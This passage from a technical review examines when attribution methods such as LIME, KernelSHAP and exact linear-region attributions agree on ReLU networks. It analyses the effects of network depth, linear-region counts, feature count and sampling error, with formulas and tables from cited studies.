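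Agreement was higher in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a second gradient method on a small neural network that classified the sentiment of SST-2 sentences. The classifier's inputs were 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Spearman correlations among the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and the two gradient methods agreed better with each other than with SHAP. Correlations between random rankings of 116 features have a standard deviation of 0.09, so even 0.42 is far above chance. Agreement may have been higher partly because the classifier is much simpler than the language model behind it.

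### Images and signals

Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of the predictions that ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, made for 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed very closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

The two comparisons use different features. LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels, which here were regions outlined by hand in an annotated dataset, such as a dog or the background. An image has only a few of them. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and a standard ResNet-18 input has 50,176 of those (224 × 224).

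Larger units can raise agreement because they average out noise. Suppose each pixel's score under either method is the sum of two parts. One part is the same for both methods and for all pixels in a region, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across regions. The other is random, independent for each pixel and method, with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the methods over pixels is then

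0.1² / (0.1² + 1²) = 0.01

Averaging over regions of 1,000 pixels divides the variance of the random part by 1,000, and the correlation becomes

0.1² / (0.1² + 1²/1,000) = 0.91

The same scores can therefore look unrelated pixel by pixel and nearly identical region by region.

It is unclear how much of the actual gap comes from the unit, because the methods also differ. LIME and KernelSHAP differ mainly in how they weight the samples, and with so few regions, 100 samples can cover most of the possible combinations. Integrated Gradients measures contributions, while SmoothGrad measures slopes. Even for a linear model, signed slopes and contributions are uncorrelated if pixel values average zero and are independent of the weights. A fairer test would add up the gradient methods' scores within the same regions before ranking them. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain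 the same output and use features of the same size before looking for other causes of disagreement.

In a study of sleep recordings, two methods agreed on which channels mattered but much less on when they mattered. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, applied DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP, with the same random-noise baselines, to a convolutional neural network that detects brief awakenings from dozens of channels, such as breathing, muscle activity and pulse. When they ranked the channels by the sum of their positive scores, the Spearman correlation between the two methods was 0.93, and the top three channels were the same. When they compared the scores over time within each channel, most correlations were weak and only one was moderate.

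Kraft and colleagues call the channel ranking global, but the comparison examines one randomly selected awakening. The 0.93 therefore appears to reflect adding up scores over time, not averaging over many predictions. Adding up scores can hide disagreement about when a channel mattered. DeepLIFT ranked the pulse channel second across the whole dataset, but in the awakening they examined, DeepLIFT and Grad-SHAP agreed less on that channel's scores over time than on any other channel's.

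## Does agreement fall as networks get deeper?

Existing experiments don't show that depth by itself lowers agreement. They suggest that LIME, SHAP and exact attributions agree less when a network's slopes change a lot over the distances that LIME and SHAP sample. Deeper networks tend to have more linear regions, and so more places where the slopes can change, but they usually also have more units. Theory and measurements both indicate that the number of regions depends mainly on the number of units.

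### How linear regions cause disagreement

An exact attribution uses the slopes of the linear region that contains the input. LIME and SHAP query the model at other points, many of which lie in regions with different slopes. Continuous LIME, for example, averages the slopes across its Gaussian samples. SHAP replaces features with baseline or background values, and each replacement can move the input across several region boundaries.

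Crossing one boundary switches one hidden unit on or off. The slope for feature i then changes by

(slope of the output with respect to the unit) × (slope of the unit's weighted sum with respect to feature i)

If the unit hardly affects the output, the boundary splits a region in two but barely changes the slopes. A network can therefore have thousands of regions and still behave almost like a linear model. The methods can differ greatly only if the sampled points cover several regions with different slopes.

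A simplified calculation separates the two conditions. Suppose the sampled points cover m regions equally, including the input's own, and the slopes in any two regions have correlation ρ across features. If the slopes vary equally in every region, the correlation between the exact slopes and the average over all m regions is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

| Correlation between regions' slopes | 2 regions | 10 regions | Very many regions |
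|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Even a very large number of regions barely lowers agreement if their slopes are similar, but if the slopes differ, most of the drop occurs by the time the points cover about ten regions. In real networks, neighbouring regions have more similar slopes than distant ones, so a method that samples close to the input should show higher agreement than the formula suggests.

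### Region counts in Re3's networks

Barua and colleagues counted the regions that contained at least one training example in each of their networks.

| Dataset | Training examples | 1 layer, 8 units | 2 layers, 12 units | 3 layers, 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 120 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Seeds | 168 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| AGMP | 25,592 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| CDC diabetes | 202,944 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
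| Spambase | 3,680 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

Deeper networks also spread the test examples more thinly across regions. On the diabetes data, the largest region held 67% of them with one layer, 22% with two and 5% with three. On Spambase with three layers, 235 of the 507 regions that contained test e-mails contained no training e-mails.

The extra units could account for this growth without any help from depth. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's boundary is a flat hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use a standard formula for the number of regions that m such hyperplanes create in d dimensions:

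C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

With AGMP's six features, a single layer of 8 units creates 247 regions, 12 units create 2,510 and 28 units create 499,178. Most of these regions contain no data, but the increase from 12 to 28 units is more than large enough to allow a tenfold rise in the number that do.

Adding layers did not always increase the number of regions either. In one of Barua and colleagues' image experiments, convolutional layers reduced each handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to 128 features, and a ReLU network then classified the digit from those features. The number of regions in the ReLU network fell from 6,623 to 4,957 as it became deeper.

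For Iris, Barua and colleagues also measured how far each of the 30 test flowers was from the nearest boundary. The median distance fell from 0.145 with two hidden layers to 0.109 with three, and the largest fell from 1.009 to 0.726. The number of flowers more than 0.5 from a boundary was 8 with one layer, 7 with two and 2 with three.

These distances are only approximate. Barua and colleagues divide the absolute value of a unit's weighted sum, bias included, by the length of its incoming weight vector. This gives the distance in input space for a first-layer unit, but for a later unit it gives a distance in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) gives the exact formula, which divides by the length of the weighted sum's gradient with respect to the input. If a second-layer unit has a weighted sum of 0.3, an incoming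 weight vector of length 1 and a gradient of length 3, the boundary is 0.1 away in input space, but Barua and colleagues' method gives 0.3. The published medians for two and three layers could therefore be too high or too low.

Even if they are right, the drop in median distance to a boundary from 0.145 to 0.109 may have little effect on LIME. Default LIME draws each feature from the whole range of the training data. With four standardised features, a typical sample lies about √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.8 from the input, or about 20 to 26 times the median distance to a boundary. Most samples therefore probably fall outside the input's region in both networks.

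This may help explain why, on the diabetes data, the Spearman correlation between LIME's global ranking and the exact one fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 between one layer and three, while the number of regions rose about a hundredfold. Averaging probably helped too, because Re3's global scores combine the slopes of every region that contains a test example, much as LIME averages over regions. More regions should lower agreement more for single predictions, whose rankings Barua and colleagues did not compare systematically.

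### Changing the regions while keeping the depth fixed

Sun and colleagues did compare rankings for single predictions. All their networks here had two hidden layers of 20 units. They trained the networks on German Credit for 20 epochs, varying the strength of an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. The resulting networks had 11 to 634 linear regions. For 50 random test applicants, they compared the top five features according to LIME, KernelSHAP (both with default settings) and the exact local formulas, which they extracted with Aletheia.

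Agreement tended to fall on every measure as the number of regions grew. At 634 regions, LIME put the same feature as the exact ranking in 32 of the 250 top-five positions across the 50 applicants (mean rank agreement 0.128), and SHAP did so in 47 (0.188). Chance would produce 12 or 13 matches. Signed rank agreement between LIME and SHAP also fell, from 0.820 at 11 regions to 0.244 at 634.

At 634 regions, LIME and SHAP still matched each other better than either matched the exact ranking. Rank agreement can't be lower than signed rank agreement, so the rank agreement between LIME and SHAP was at least 0.244. The region mechanism predicts this pattern, because LIME and SHAP both query points in many regions, while the exact ranking depends on only one region.

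However, the networks with the most regions were poor models. Beyond about 150 regions, the gap between training and test performance widened, a sign of overfitting. The dataset has only 1,000 applicants, so a network with 634 regions has fewer than two applicants per region on average. Practitioners would normally choose a stronger penalty. When Sun and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with a fixed penalty of 0.0008, the weighted Kendall correlation with the exact ranking was 0.87 for both LIME and SHAP. That measure is less strict than rank agreement, but the result shows that LIME and SHAP don't have to disagree strongly with the exact ranking on a network of this size.

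A strong L1 penalty can also remove a feature's influence entirely and weaken interactions between the features that remain. A ranking with a few clearly important features is easier to reproduce than one with 20 features of similar importance. Agreement fell as the penalty was relaxed, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of regions from the effect of these other changes. In Barua and colleagues' tests, regularisation did not even reliably reduce the number of regions. An L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without favouring zeros, sometimes produced more regions than no penalty.

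The paper carries no date or venue. Adam Sun's résumé links it to an internship at the bank Wells Fargo from June to September 2022, and describes the internship as including analyses to showcase the advantages of inherently interpretable models over post-hoc methods. Sun's home page does not list the paper among the publications. It is probably an unpublished manuscript from 2022, so its numbers deserve some caution.

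### Why trained networks have fewer regions than they could

In principle, depth can greatly increase the number of linear regions. Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* describes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that a deep network can compute with only 3n + 4 units, so 34 units can produce 1,024 teeth. A network with a single hidden layer would need a unit for nearly every bend. But the construction depends on precisely chosen weights, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases removes much of the structure.

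Hanin and Rolnick prove that in networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. A unit creates a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses its threshold. To create many boundaries along one line, the sum would have to cross the threshold many times, which takes steep or finely coordinated slopes. Such slopes rarely arise from random weights and seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

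Training changed the number of regions along a line very little. In networks trained on MNIST to 95–98% accuracy, it stayed close to n, the number of units. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n.

The second paper extends the result to whole regions of the input space. For a network with N units and d input features, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T × N)ᵈ / d!, provided N is at least d. T is a constant that depends on the sizes of the gradients and the spread of the biases, and depth does not appear separately in the bound. To test whether training could greatly increase the number of regions, Hanin and Rolnick trained a network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task on which extra regions would help. The theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions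 before training, and training increased the number by only a small constant factor.

These results concern averages. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects how much networks vary, so one deep network may have many more regions than another of the same size. But by their account, the number of units predicts the average network's region count better than the number of layers does.

### Shattered gradients

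Depth could still reduce agreement by making the slopes in different regions less alike. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) show in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that this happens in untrained ReLU networks. For networks with a single input, they plotted the slope at 256 evenly spaced points. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one point was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next.

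The explanation comes from counting the active paths from a feature to the output, whose weight products add up to the slope. In an untrained network these products are random, uncorrelated and zero on average, so two inputs have correlated slopes only to the extent that they share active paths. Suppose each input switches on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Then half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. The share of active paths that survives halves with each layer, and after L layers the correlation between the slopes is

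1/2ᴸ

This is 0.5 for one layer, 0.125 for three and 0.001 for ten. If we use these values as ρ in the earlier formula, with very many regions, the correlation between the exact slopes and their average over the regions is 0.71 for one layer, 0.35 for three and 0.03 for ten. In an untrained ten-layer network, LIME with a wide cloud would therefore be almost unrelated to the exact slopes, even with unlimited samples.

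Residual connections slow this decline by adding a layer's input to its output, so that part of the signal bypasses the ReLU units. With them, the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ in Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's values over a batch of examples. If the network also uses it and multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is then 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1, compared with practically zero without residual connections.

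The theory applies at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. If petal width helps to identify a species almost everywhere, training should give its slope a similar value in many regions, which random weights do not. The assumption about shared units also fits networks with batch normalisation best. In networks without batch normalisation, they found that the share of units active for both inputs rises with depth, which should keep the slopes more alike.

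Some gradient shattering may remain after training in very deep networks. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) warns that the gradient can then change much faster than the prediction, which makes explanations based on it noisy. LIME and SHAP could disagree with the exact attribution in such a network mainly because the exact attribution changes so much between nearly identical inputs.

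### Smooth activations

Networks with smooth activation functions have no linear regions, because their units have no sharp on/off boundary. Backpropagation still gives the exact slope at the input, but the formula Ax + D no longer describes the network over a whole region. How well LIME or SHAP agrees with the gradient depends on how much the slope changes over the distance that the method samples.

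Smoothing the activation function brings the slope and LIME's coefficient closer only if it rounds off the function over distances similar to those that LIME samples. For the earlier function 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ at x₁ = 1.5, the slope for x₁ is 2, while Gaussian LIME with width 1 gives 1.38. Replacing ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), rounds off the corner. The slope becomes 1.24 and LIME's coefficient 1.20, so the gap almost disappears. With a much sharper softplus, ln(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10, the slope is 1.99 and LIME's coefficient is about 1.38, nearly the same as with ReLU.

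*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) supports this view for images. It attributes the noisy look of gradients to the network's architecture and links their rapid variation to how sharply the network's function bends. A smooth activation function can reduce that sharpness, but a deep network can still combine many gentle curves into a function that changes quickly.

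### Tests of depth itself

The closest evidence to a direct test comes from image classifiers. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) compares residual networks with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Its score, IDSDS, measures how well attributions match the change in the model's output when part of the image is deleted. Greater depth lowered the score, and so did greater width for most methods. Gaining accuracy through depth lowered the score more than gaining it through width.

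This suggests that attributions become less accurate in deeper networks, even with residual connections. But the score measures how well each method matches the effects of deletion, not how well the methods agree with each other. Two methods can both become less accurate and still rank the features alike. The deeper networks also have more parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the image area that human annotators marked as relevant. In one set of results, this share ranged from 0.23 to 0.35 for an 18-layer network and from 0.23 to 0.30 for a 101-layer network. These small differences are weak evidence about the attributions' accuracy, because a model can rely on pixels outside the marked area. They provide no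 evidence about agreement, because the measure doesn't compare attributions with each other.

Agreement can also change substantially while the architecture stays the same. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between two attribution methods. On three datasets, this raised agreement on unseen examples, including between methods that the penalty did not use. They also examined the resulting loss in predictive performance. Like the L1 experiment, this shows that the function a network learns affects agreement, so the number of layers alone does not determine it.

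Depth could plausibly affect agreement, especially in very deep networks without residual connections, but nobody has yet isolated its effect in trained networks. Barua and colleagues changed depth and the number of units together, and Sun and colleagues kept depth fixed. Krishna and colleagues compared logistic regression with a neural network, which differ in far more than depth. A clean test would vary depth while holding the number of units constant, for example with one layer of 24 units, two layers of 12 and three layers of 8. It would train each network several times, match the networks for accuracy and compare feature rankings for single predictions.

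## Does agreement fall as the number of features grows?

Agreement does not fall steadily across datasets as the number of features grows. In one set of tests on ReLU networks, LIME and SHAP both matched the exact rankings much better on a dataset with 20 features than on one with 14. But adding features does tend to make both methods' rankings of single predictions less repeatable, which limits how closely they can agree with any other ranking.

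### What changes when a dataset has more features

Extra features can affect measured agreement because they increase the number of possible orderings, the number of features with nearly equal scores, the number of correlated features and the sampling error of LIME and SHAP.

Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, and 57 features in about 4 × 10⁷⁶ ways. Adding features lowers the top-k overlap and rank agreement expected by chance, but the Spearman correlation expected by chance is zero for any number of features.

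Nearly equal scores do lower the Spearman correlation. Wide tables often contain a few influential features and many weak ones. Suppose two methods rank the same five features first, in the same order, but order the other m features at random. With d = m + 5 features in total, their expected Spearman correlation is

1 − m(m² − 1) / (d(d² − 1))

The correlation is 0.88 with 10 features, 0.58 with 20 and 0.24 with 57. The top five features match perfectly in all three cases, so a low correlation on a dataset with many features can come entirely from disagreement about features that hardly matter.

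With more features, some are also more likely to be correlated, because the number of pairs grows from 6 with four features to 1,596 with 57. LIME and the common form of SHAP change features independently, which can create impossible inputs, such as a wheat kernel with a large area and a small perimeter. Training data do not constrain the network's output for such inputs, so its slopes there can differ from its slopes at the real input. The exact attribution uses only the slopes at the real input.

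### Sampling error in LIME

LIME's distance kernel gives more weight to samples near the input, but in high dimensions few samples are near it. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) gives the weight of a sample at distance D as exp(−D² / (2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. If the samples come from a standard Gaussian centred on the input, D² averages d, the number of features, so the typical distance grows as √d.

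The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about as much information as the weighted ones. For this Gaussian and a width of 1, it is roughly the number of samples times 0.75^(d/2). With 5,000 samples, the effective sample size is about 2,800 for 4 features, 500 for 16 and just over one for 57, which is too small to estimate 57 coefficients reliably.

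LIME's software widens the kernel as features are added, which avoids wasting most of the samples as a narrow kernel would. The default width that Wang and colleagues list, about 2.37, equals 0.75√d for ten features. With 57 features the same rule gives 5.66, and the effective sample size stays at about 97% of the total. But most samples then get similar weights, so LIME loses most of its focus on the neighbourhood of the input.

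On tabular data, feature values vary within each of default LIME's bins, which adds further noise. In a linear model with d equally important features, the variance of that noise is proportional to d. Going from 4 features to 57 therefore makes each coefficient's standard error about 3.8 times as large, and LIME needs about 14 times as many samples to offset the increase.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that sampling error affects LIME's rankings. They simulated data from known functions, trained models on them and compared LIME's global ranking for each model with its ranking for the true function. Averaging over several random seeds brought the two rankings closer together. Raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 10,000 while making the kernel extremely wide also brought them closer, although the wider kernel changes what LIME estimates.

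### Sampling error in KernelSHAP

With 4 features, KernelSHAP can easily use all 16 masks of present and absent features. With 16 features there are 65,536 masks, and with 57 there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, so it has to sample them.

A rough formula shows how the resulting error, which comes from interactions, depends on the number of features d and the number of masks n. Suppose the masks are random draws in proportion to their Shapley weights, n is much larger than d, and the part of the output that the regression misses behaves like noise with standard deviation s. The standard error of each score is then about

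s · √(2H(1 − 1/d) / n), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1)

Halving the error takes four times as many masks. The number of features has a weaker effect. The standard error is 1.7 s/√n with 4 features, 2.5 s/√n with 16 and 3.0 s/√n with 57. It rises because the Shapley weights favour masks in which nearly all features are absent or nearly all are present, and these masks provide little information about how one feature's effect differs from another's.

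Rankings become less reliable than the standard errors alone indicate, because the average score also shrinks as features are added. The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, so if that change stays the same, the average score is proportional to 1/d, where d is the number of features. Between 4 and 57 features, the average score becomes 14 times smaller while the standard error nearly doubles. The error is then about 26 times as large relative to the average score, and offsetting that would take roughly 670 times as many masks. If a few features account for most of the output, however, their scores remain large and the noise mainly changes the order of the weak features.

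### Seed stability in Re3's networks

Barua and colleagues measured how much the rankings change between random seeds. On each of their five datasets, they explained the three-layer network's predictions for 15 test inputs 50 times. The table gives the number of times the top feature changed and the Spearman correlation between rankings from different seeds.

| Dataset | Features | LIME stability | SHAP stability | LIME, top feature changed | SHAP, top feature changed |
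|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 0.677 | 0.941 | 302 | 60 |
| AGMP | 6 | 0.669 | 0.807 | 233 | 108 |
| Seeds | 7 | 0.671 | 0.915 | 276 | 84 |
| CDC diabetes | 16 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 390 | 160 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.094 | 0.508 | 648 | 419 |

Re3 uses no sampling, so its stability was 1 on every dataset and its top feature never changed. On Spambase, LIME's rankings from two seeds were almost unrelated. If the count covers changes between consecutive runs, LIME's top feature changed in 88% of the 735 possible cases.

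Barua and colleagues conclude that sampling-based methods become less reliable as features are added. SHAP's results mostly fit this, although its rankings were less stable on AGMP than on Seeds, which has one more feature. LIME's stability does not decline between 4 and 16 features, so the conclusion for LIME depends on Spambase alone.

SHAP's instability on Iris probably didn't come from using too few masks, because with four features and fixed background data, KernelSHAP could use all 16 masks and return the same scores every time. The seed may have changed the background data, or the researchers may have used a different estimator.

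LIME's result of 0.094 on Spambase is also hard to reconcile with another measure from the same test. LIME's scores varied in size by an average of 18.5% between seeds, compared with 35% for SHAP. If every feature's score varied that little, the order could be nearly random only if the 57 scores were almost equal. But in LIME's global scores for this network, the top five features average 0.097 more than the bottom five, its largest such gap on any dataset. The two stability measures may therefore measure different things, and the 0.094 deserves some caution.

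### How instability limits agreement

Seed stability limits how well a method's feature ranking for a single prediction can match any other ranking. To derive the limit, we subtract the mean from each run's ranks and scale the result to a vector u of length 1. The Spearman correlation between two runs is then the dot product of their vectors. If R is the average correlation between pairs of runs, then ū, the average of the vectors over many runs, has length √R.

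A fixed ranking, such as Re3's, is also a vector q of length 1. Its average correlation with the runs is

q · ū ≤ √R

because the dot product of ū with a vector of length 1 cannot exceed the length of ū. This is the attenuation formula from the theory of measurement error. It also holds when R is an average over several inputs.

On Spambase, LIME's average correlation with any fixed feature ranking for a single prediction can therefore be at most √0.094, or about 0.31. For SHAP, the maximum is √0.508, or about 0.71. The average correlation between LIME and SHAP can be at most √(0.094 × 0.508), or about 0.22. On the other four datasets, the maximum correlation with a fixed ranking is 0.82 to 0.86 for LIME and 0.85 to 0.97 for SHAP. A method reaches its maximum only if the fixed ranking has the same pattern as the average of the method's runs.

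Global rankings can exceed these ceilings because averaging cancels independent errors. If n explanations share the same underlying ranking and have independent errors, averaging them raises the stability from R to about

nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

For LIME on Spambase, averaging 15 explanations would raise stability from 0.094 to 0.61 and the ceiling from 0.31 to 0.78. Averaging over all 921 test e-mails would raise the ceiling to almost 1. This calculation assumes that all e-mails share one feature ranking, which is not true of real e-mails, but it shows how quickly averaging can cancel noise.

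For the same network, the global correlations with Re3 are 0.48 for LIME and 0.79 for SHAP. Both are above the ceilings for single predictions, which fits this explanation. If the errors largely cancelled, most of the remaining gap between LIME and Re3 must come from a consistent difference in what they measure. Averaging absolute scores doesn't cancel the errors in the same way, because noise biases those averages upward.

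Averaging a single prediction's attributions over several seeds has the same benefit. By the same formula, reaching a stability of 0.9 on Spambase would take about 87 runs of LIME or 9 of SHAP.

### Exact Shapley values for larger networks

Computing the Shapley values exactly also removes SHAP's sampling error. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriSHAP, an algorithm that does this for some networks without evaluating every set of features.

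VeriSHAP starts with all the feature sets in one group. It uses neural-network verification to find guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's output across the group, then combines these with the group's total Shapley weight to bound each feature's score. Next, it splits the group into sets that contain a certain feature and sets that do not, and calculates tighter bounds for each part. It stops splitting a group once the lower and upper bounds meet. This happens immediately for a linear model, and can happen for a ReLU network as soon as the masked inputs in a group all lie in one linear region.

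In tests on tabular data, ordinary enumeration ran out of GPU memory above 20 features. VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 25 features, taking a median of 316 seconds on the 25-feature dataset. With 30 features, it found each score to within 1% of the network's output. With 60, it reached 10% precision in 13 seconds. It could not find tight bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the difficulty does not depend on feature count alone.

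A precision of 10% is too coarse to rank most of 60 features. If their scores add up to roughly the network's output, the average score is less than 2% of that output. VeriSHAP found exact scores for 64 patches of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds, but only because the network's output was the same for many of the masks.

Boetius and colleagues also used the exact values to test estimators. LeverageSHAP, which favours the masks that most influence the regression, had lower mean squared errors than KernelSHAP. The results of TreeMSR, which combines a tree model with random sampling, varied widely between datasets. On the three widest tables with exact values, neither KernelSHAP nor TreeMSR could match VeriSHAP's accuracy within the available GPU memory. On one of these tables, a mushroom dataset, 100 KernelSHAP runs at the largest feasible sample size took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP found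 the exact values in 25 seconds. These tests measure errors in the scores, so they do not show how often KernelSHAP ranks features in the wrong order.

### Agreement across datasets

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that two methods can give entirely different explanations in high dimensions. Their example is an income prediction for one person, using 12 features. SHAP gave age a large score, while DiCE, which looks for small changes that would reverse the prediction, gave capital gain the largest. But they did not test whether disagreement grows with the number of features, and their datasets have only 8 to 30 features.

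Sun and colleagues provide a better test, because they compared LIME and KernelSHAP with exact local rankings on ten datasets, using ReLU networks with the same hidden layers and L1 penalty. The table shows the weighted Kendall correlation between each method's ranking and the exact ranking, averaged over 50 test examples.

| Dataset | Attributes | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
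| Aquatic Toxicity | 9 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| California Housing | 9 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Steel Industry | 11 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| MAGIC Gamma | 11 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Census Income | 14 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Bike Sharing | 16 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Bank Marketing | 17 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| German Credit | 20 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Breast Cancer | 32 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

LIME and KernelSHAP both agreed least with the exact ranking on Census Income, which has 14 attributes. Breast Cancer has the most attributes, but LIME's agreement was higher there than on four of the other datasets. Across the ten datasets in the table, the Spearman correlation between the number of attributes and agreement is −0.21 for LIME and −0.33 for KernelSHAP. With so few datasets, correlations this far from zero would often arise by chance.

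The attribute counts may differ from the number of inputs to the networks. Census Income includes categorical attributes such as occupation, and giving each category its own column would add many inputs. Sun and colleagues do not describe how they encoded these attributes.

The same paper also shows that agreement depends on the model. On Census Income, LIME's agreement rose from 0.56 for the ReLU network to 0.71 for GAMI-Net, a network built as a sum of functions of one or two features. On German Credit, it fell from 0.87 to 0.39. Census Income had the lowest LIME agreement of all the datasets for the ReLU networks and the highest for GAMI-Net. A dataset's feature count is the same for both models, so it cannot explain this reversal.

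### Adding features deliberately

In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) varied the number of features within a single dataset by adding random noise features. The dataset contained measurements of proteins and metabolites (small molecules) in 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza. The network processed proteins and metabolites in separate branches, then combined the branches to predict infection.

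The researchers added up to 4,000 noise features to the metabolites and trained ten networks at each noise level. They compared SHAP's rankings of the original features with and without the noise. The weighted Kendall correlation between the rankings generally stayed high but fell as they added more noise features.

The size of the drop depended on the network. With fixed layer sizes, the rankings changed less when the protein branch had layers of 512 units than with layers of 128. In the 128-unit design, enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch as noise was added kept the rankings more stable but worsened predictions. In the 512-unit design, the same adjustment made the rankings less stable.

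This experiment compares SHAP rankings only with other SHAP rankings, from retrained networks. Some of the change in ranking may reflect a real change in how the networks use the original features. Random starting weights also altered the rankings, and Claborne and colleagues found that even some of the highest-ranked molecules occasionally fell to the middle of the list in another training run. The study shows that adding irrelevant features can change a SHAP ranking, but not that SHAP then agrees less with LIME or an exact attribution.

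In simulations, Wang and colleagues found no consistent effect of feature count on agreement between models. They created 81 datasets with 10, 20 or 30 features, varying the number of nonlinear terms, the number of interactions and the correlation between features. For each dataset, they selected ten models whose test accuracies were within three percentage points of one another and compared the models' global feature rankings under the same attribution method. Only correlation between features had a statistically significant effect, and it lowered agreement slightly.

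Correlation may have had only a small effect because each simulated dataset had at most one correlated pair of features. A table with 57 features can have many correlated pairs or large groups of features that carry similar information, and these simulations did not include such cases.

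## Is an exact attribution the true measure of importance?

An exact attribution correctly describes a network's formula at one input, but the formula doesn't determine a single importance score for each feature. Monke and colleagues treat exact attributions as ground truth and conclude that other methods fail to reproduce them. Other researchers use different references, such as models with known weights or logical proofs about a decision, and these can contradict one another. A low correlation with any of these references shows an error only if the method was meant to measure the same thing.

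### What exactness guarantees

Putting the input into Ax + D returns the network's own logits, without sampling or a random seed. Barua and colleagues confirm that the formulas reproduce their networks' classification accuracy. Inside a linear region the slopes in A are unique, but the division of the output among the features is not. For any reference point c, the same formula for one logit is

f(x) = Σ aᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ) + (D + Σ aᵢcᵢ)

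Every choice of c gives equally exact scores, and slope times value is the choice c = 0. No feature gets credit for the constant in the last brackets, just as none did for the −2 in the earlier example 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂.

Villani and Schoots derive SHAP values from the same formula, setting c to the background mean, when the background data lie in the same region as the input. The masked inputs must also stay in that region, as with a single baseline.

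The slopes hold only inside the region. For the three-layer Iris network, Barua and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the test flowers lie within roughly 0.046 standard deviations of a boundary. The data are precise only to one millimetre, which is about 0.13 standard deviations of petal width. A one-millimetre change could therefore move many flowers into a region with a different formula. Different regions can also emphasise different features. In the two-layer network, the formula for the region with mostly virginica flowers relies on petal length and width, while the formula for the region with mostly versicolor flowers relies on sepal length.

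Slopes also fail to explain why an output is low when the function is flat. Take f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Wherever x₁ < x₂, the output and both slopes are 0, so an exact attribution cannot rank the features. The average output is 1/6, and Shapley values explain the gap between 0 and that average:

| Input | Slope times value | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
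|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0 and 0 | −0.24 | 0.07 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0 and 0 | 0.07 | −0.24 |

The low x₁ keeps the output low at the first input, and the high x₂ keeps it low at the second. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) uses a ReLU function of this kind to show that Shapley values can vary, even nonlinearly, within a region where the output is constant.

### Moving the zero point

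Multiplying a slope by the feature's value makes the score depend on where zero falls on the feature's scale. Suppose a model predicts heating demand as −2 × temperature + 5 × wind speed + 100. At 10 °C and 8 metres per second, the contributions are −20 and 40, so wind ranks first. Converting temperature to kelvin keeps the slope at −2 and raises the constant by 546, so every prediction stays the same. But temperature's contribution becomes −566, and temperature now ranks first.

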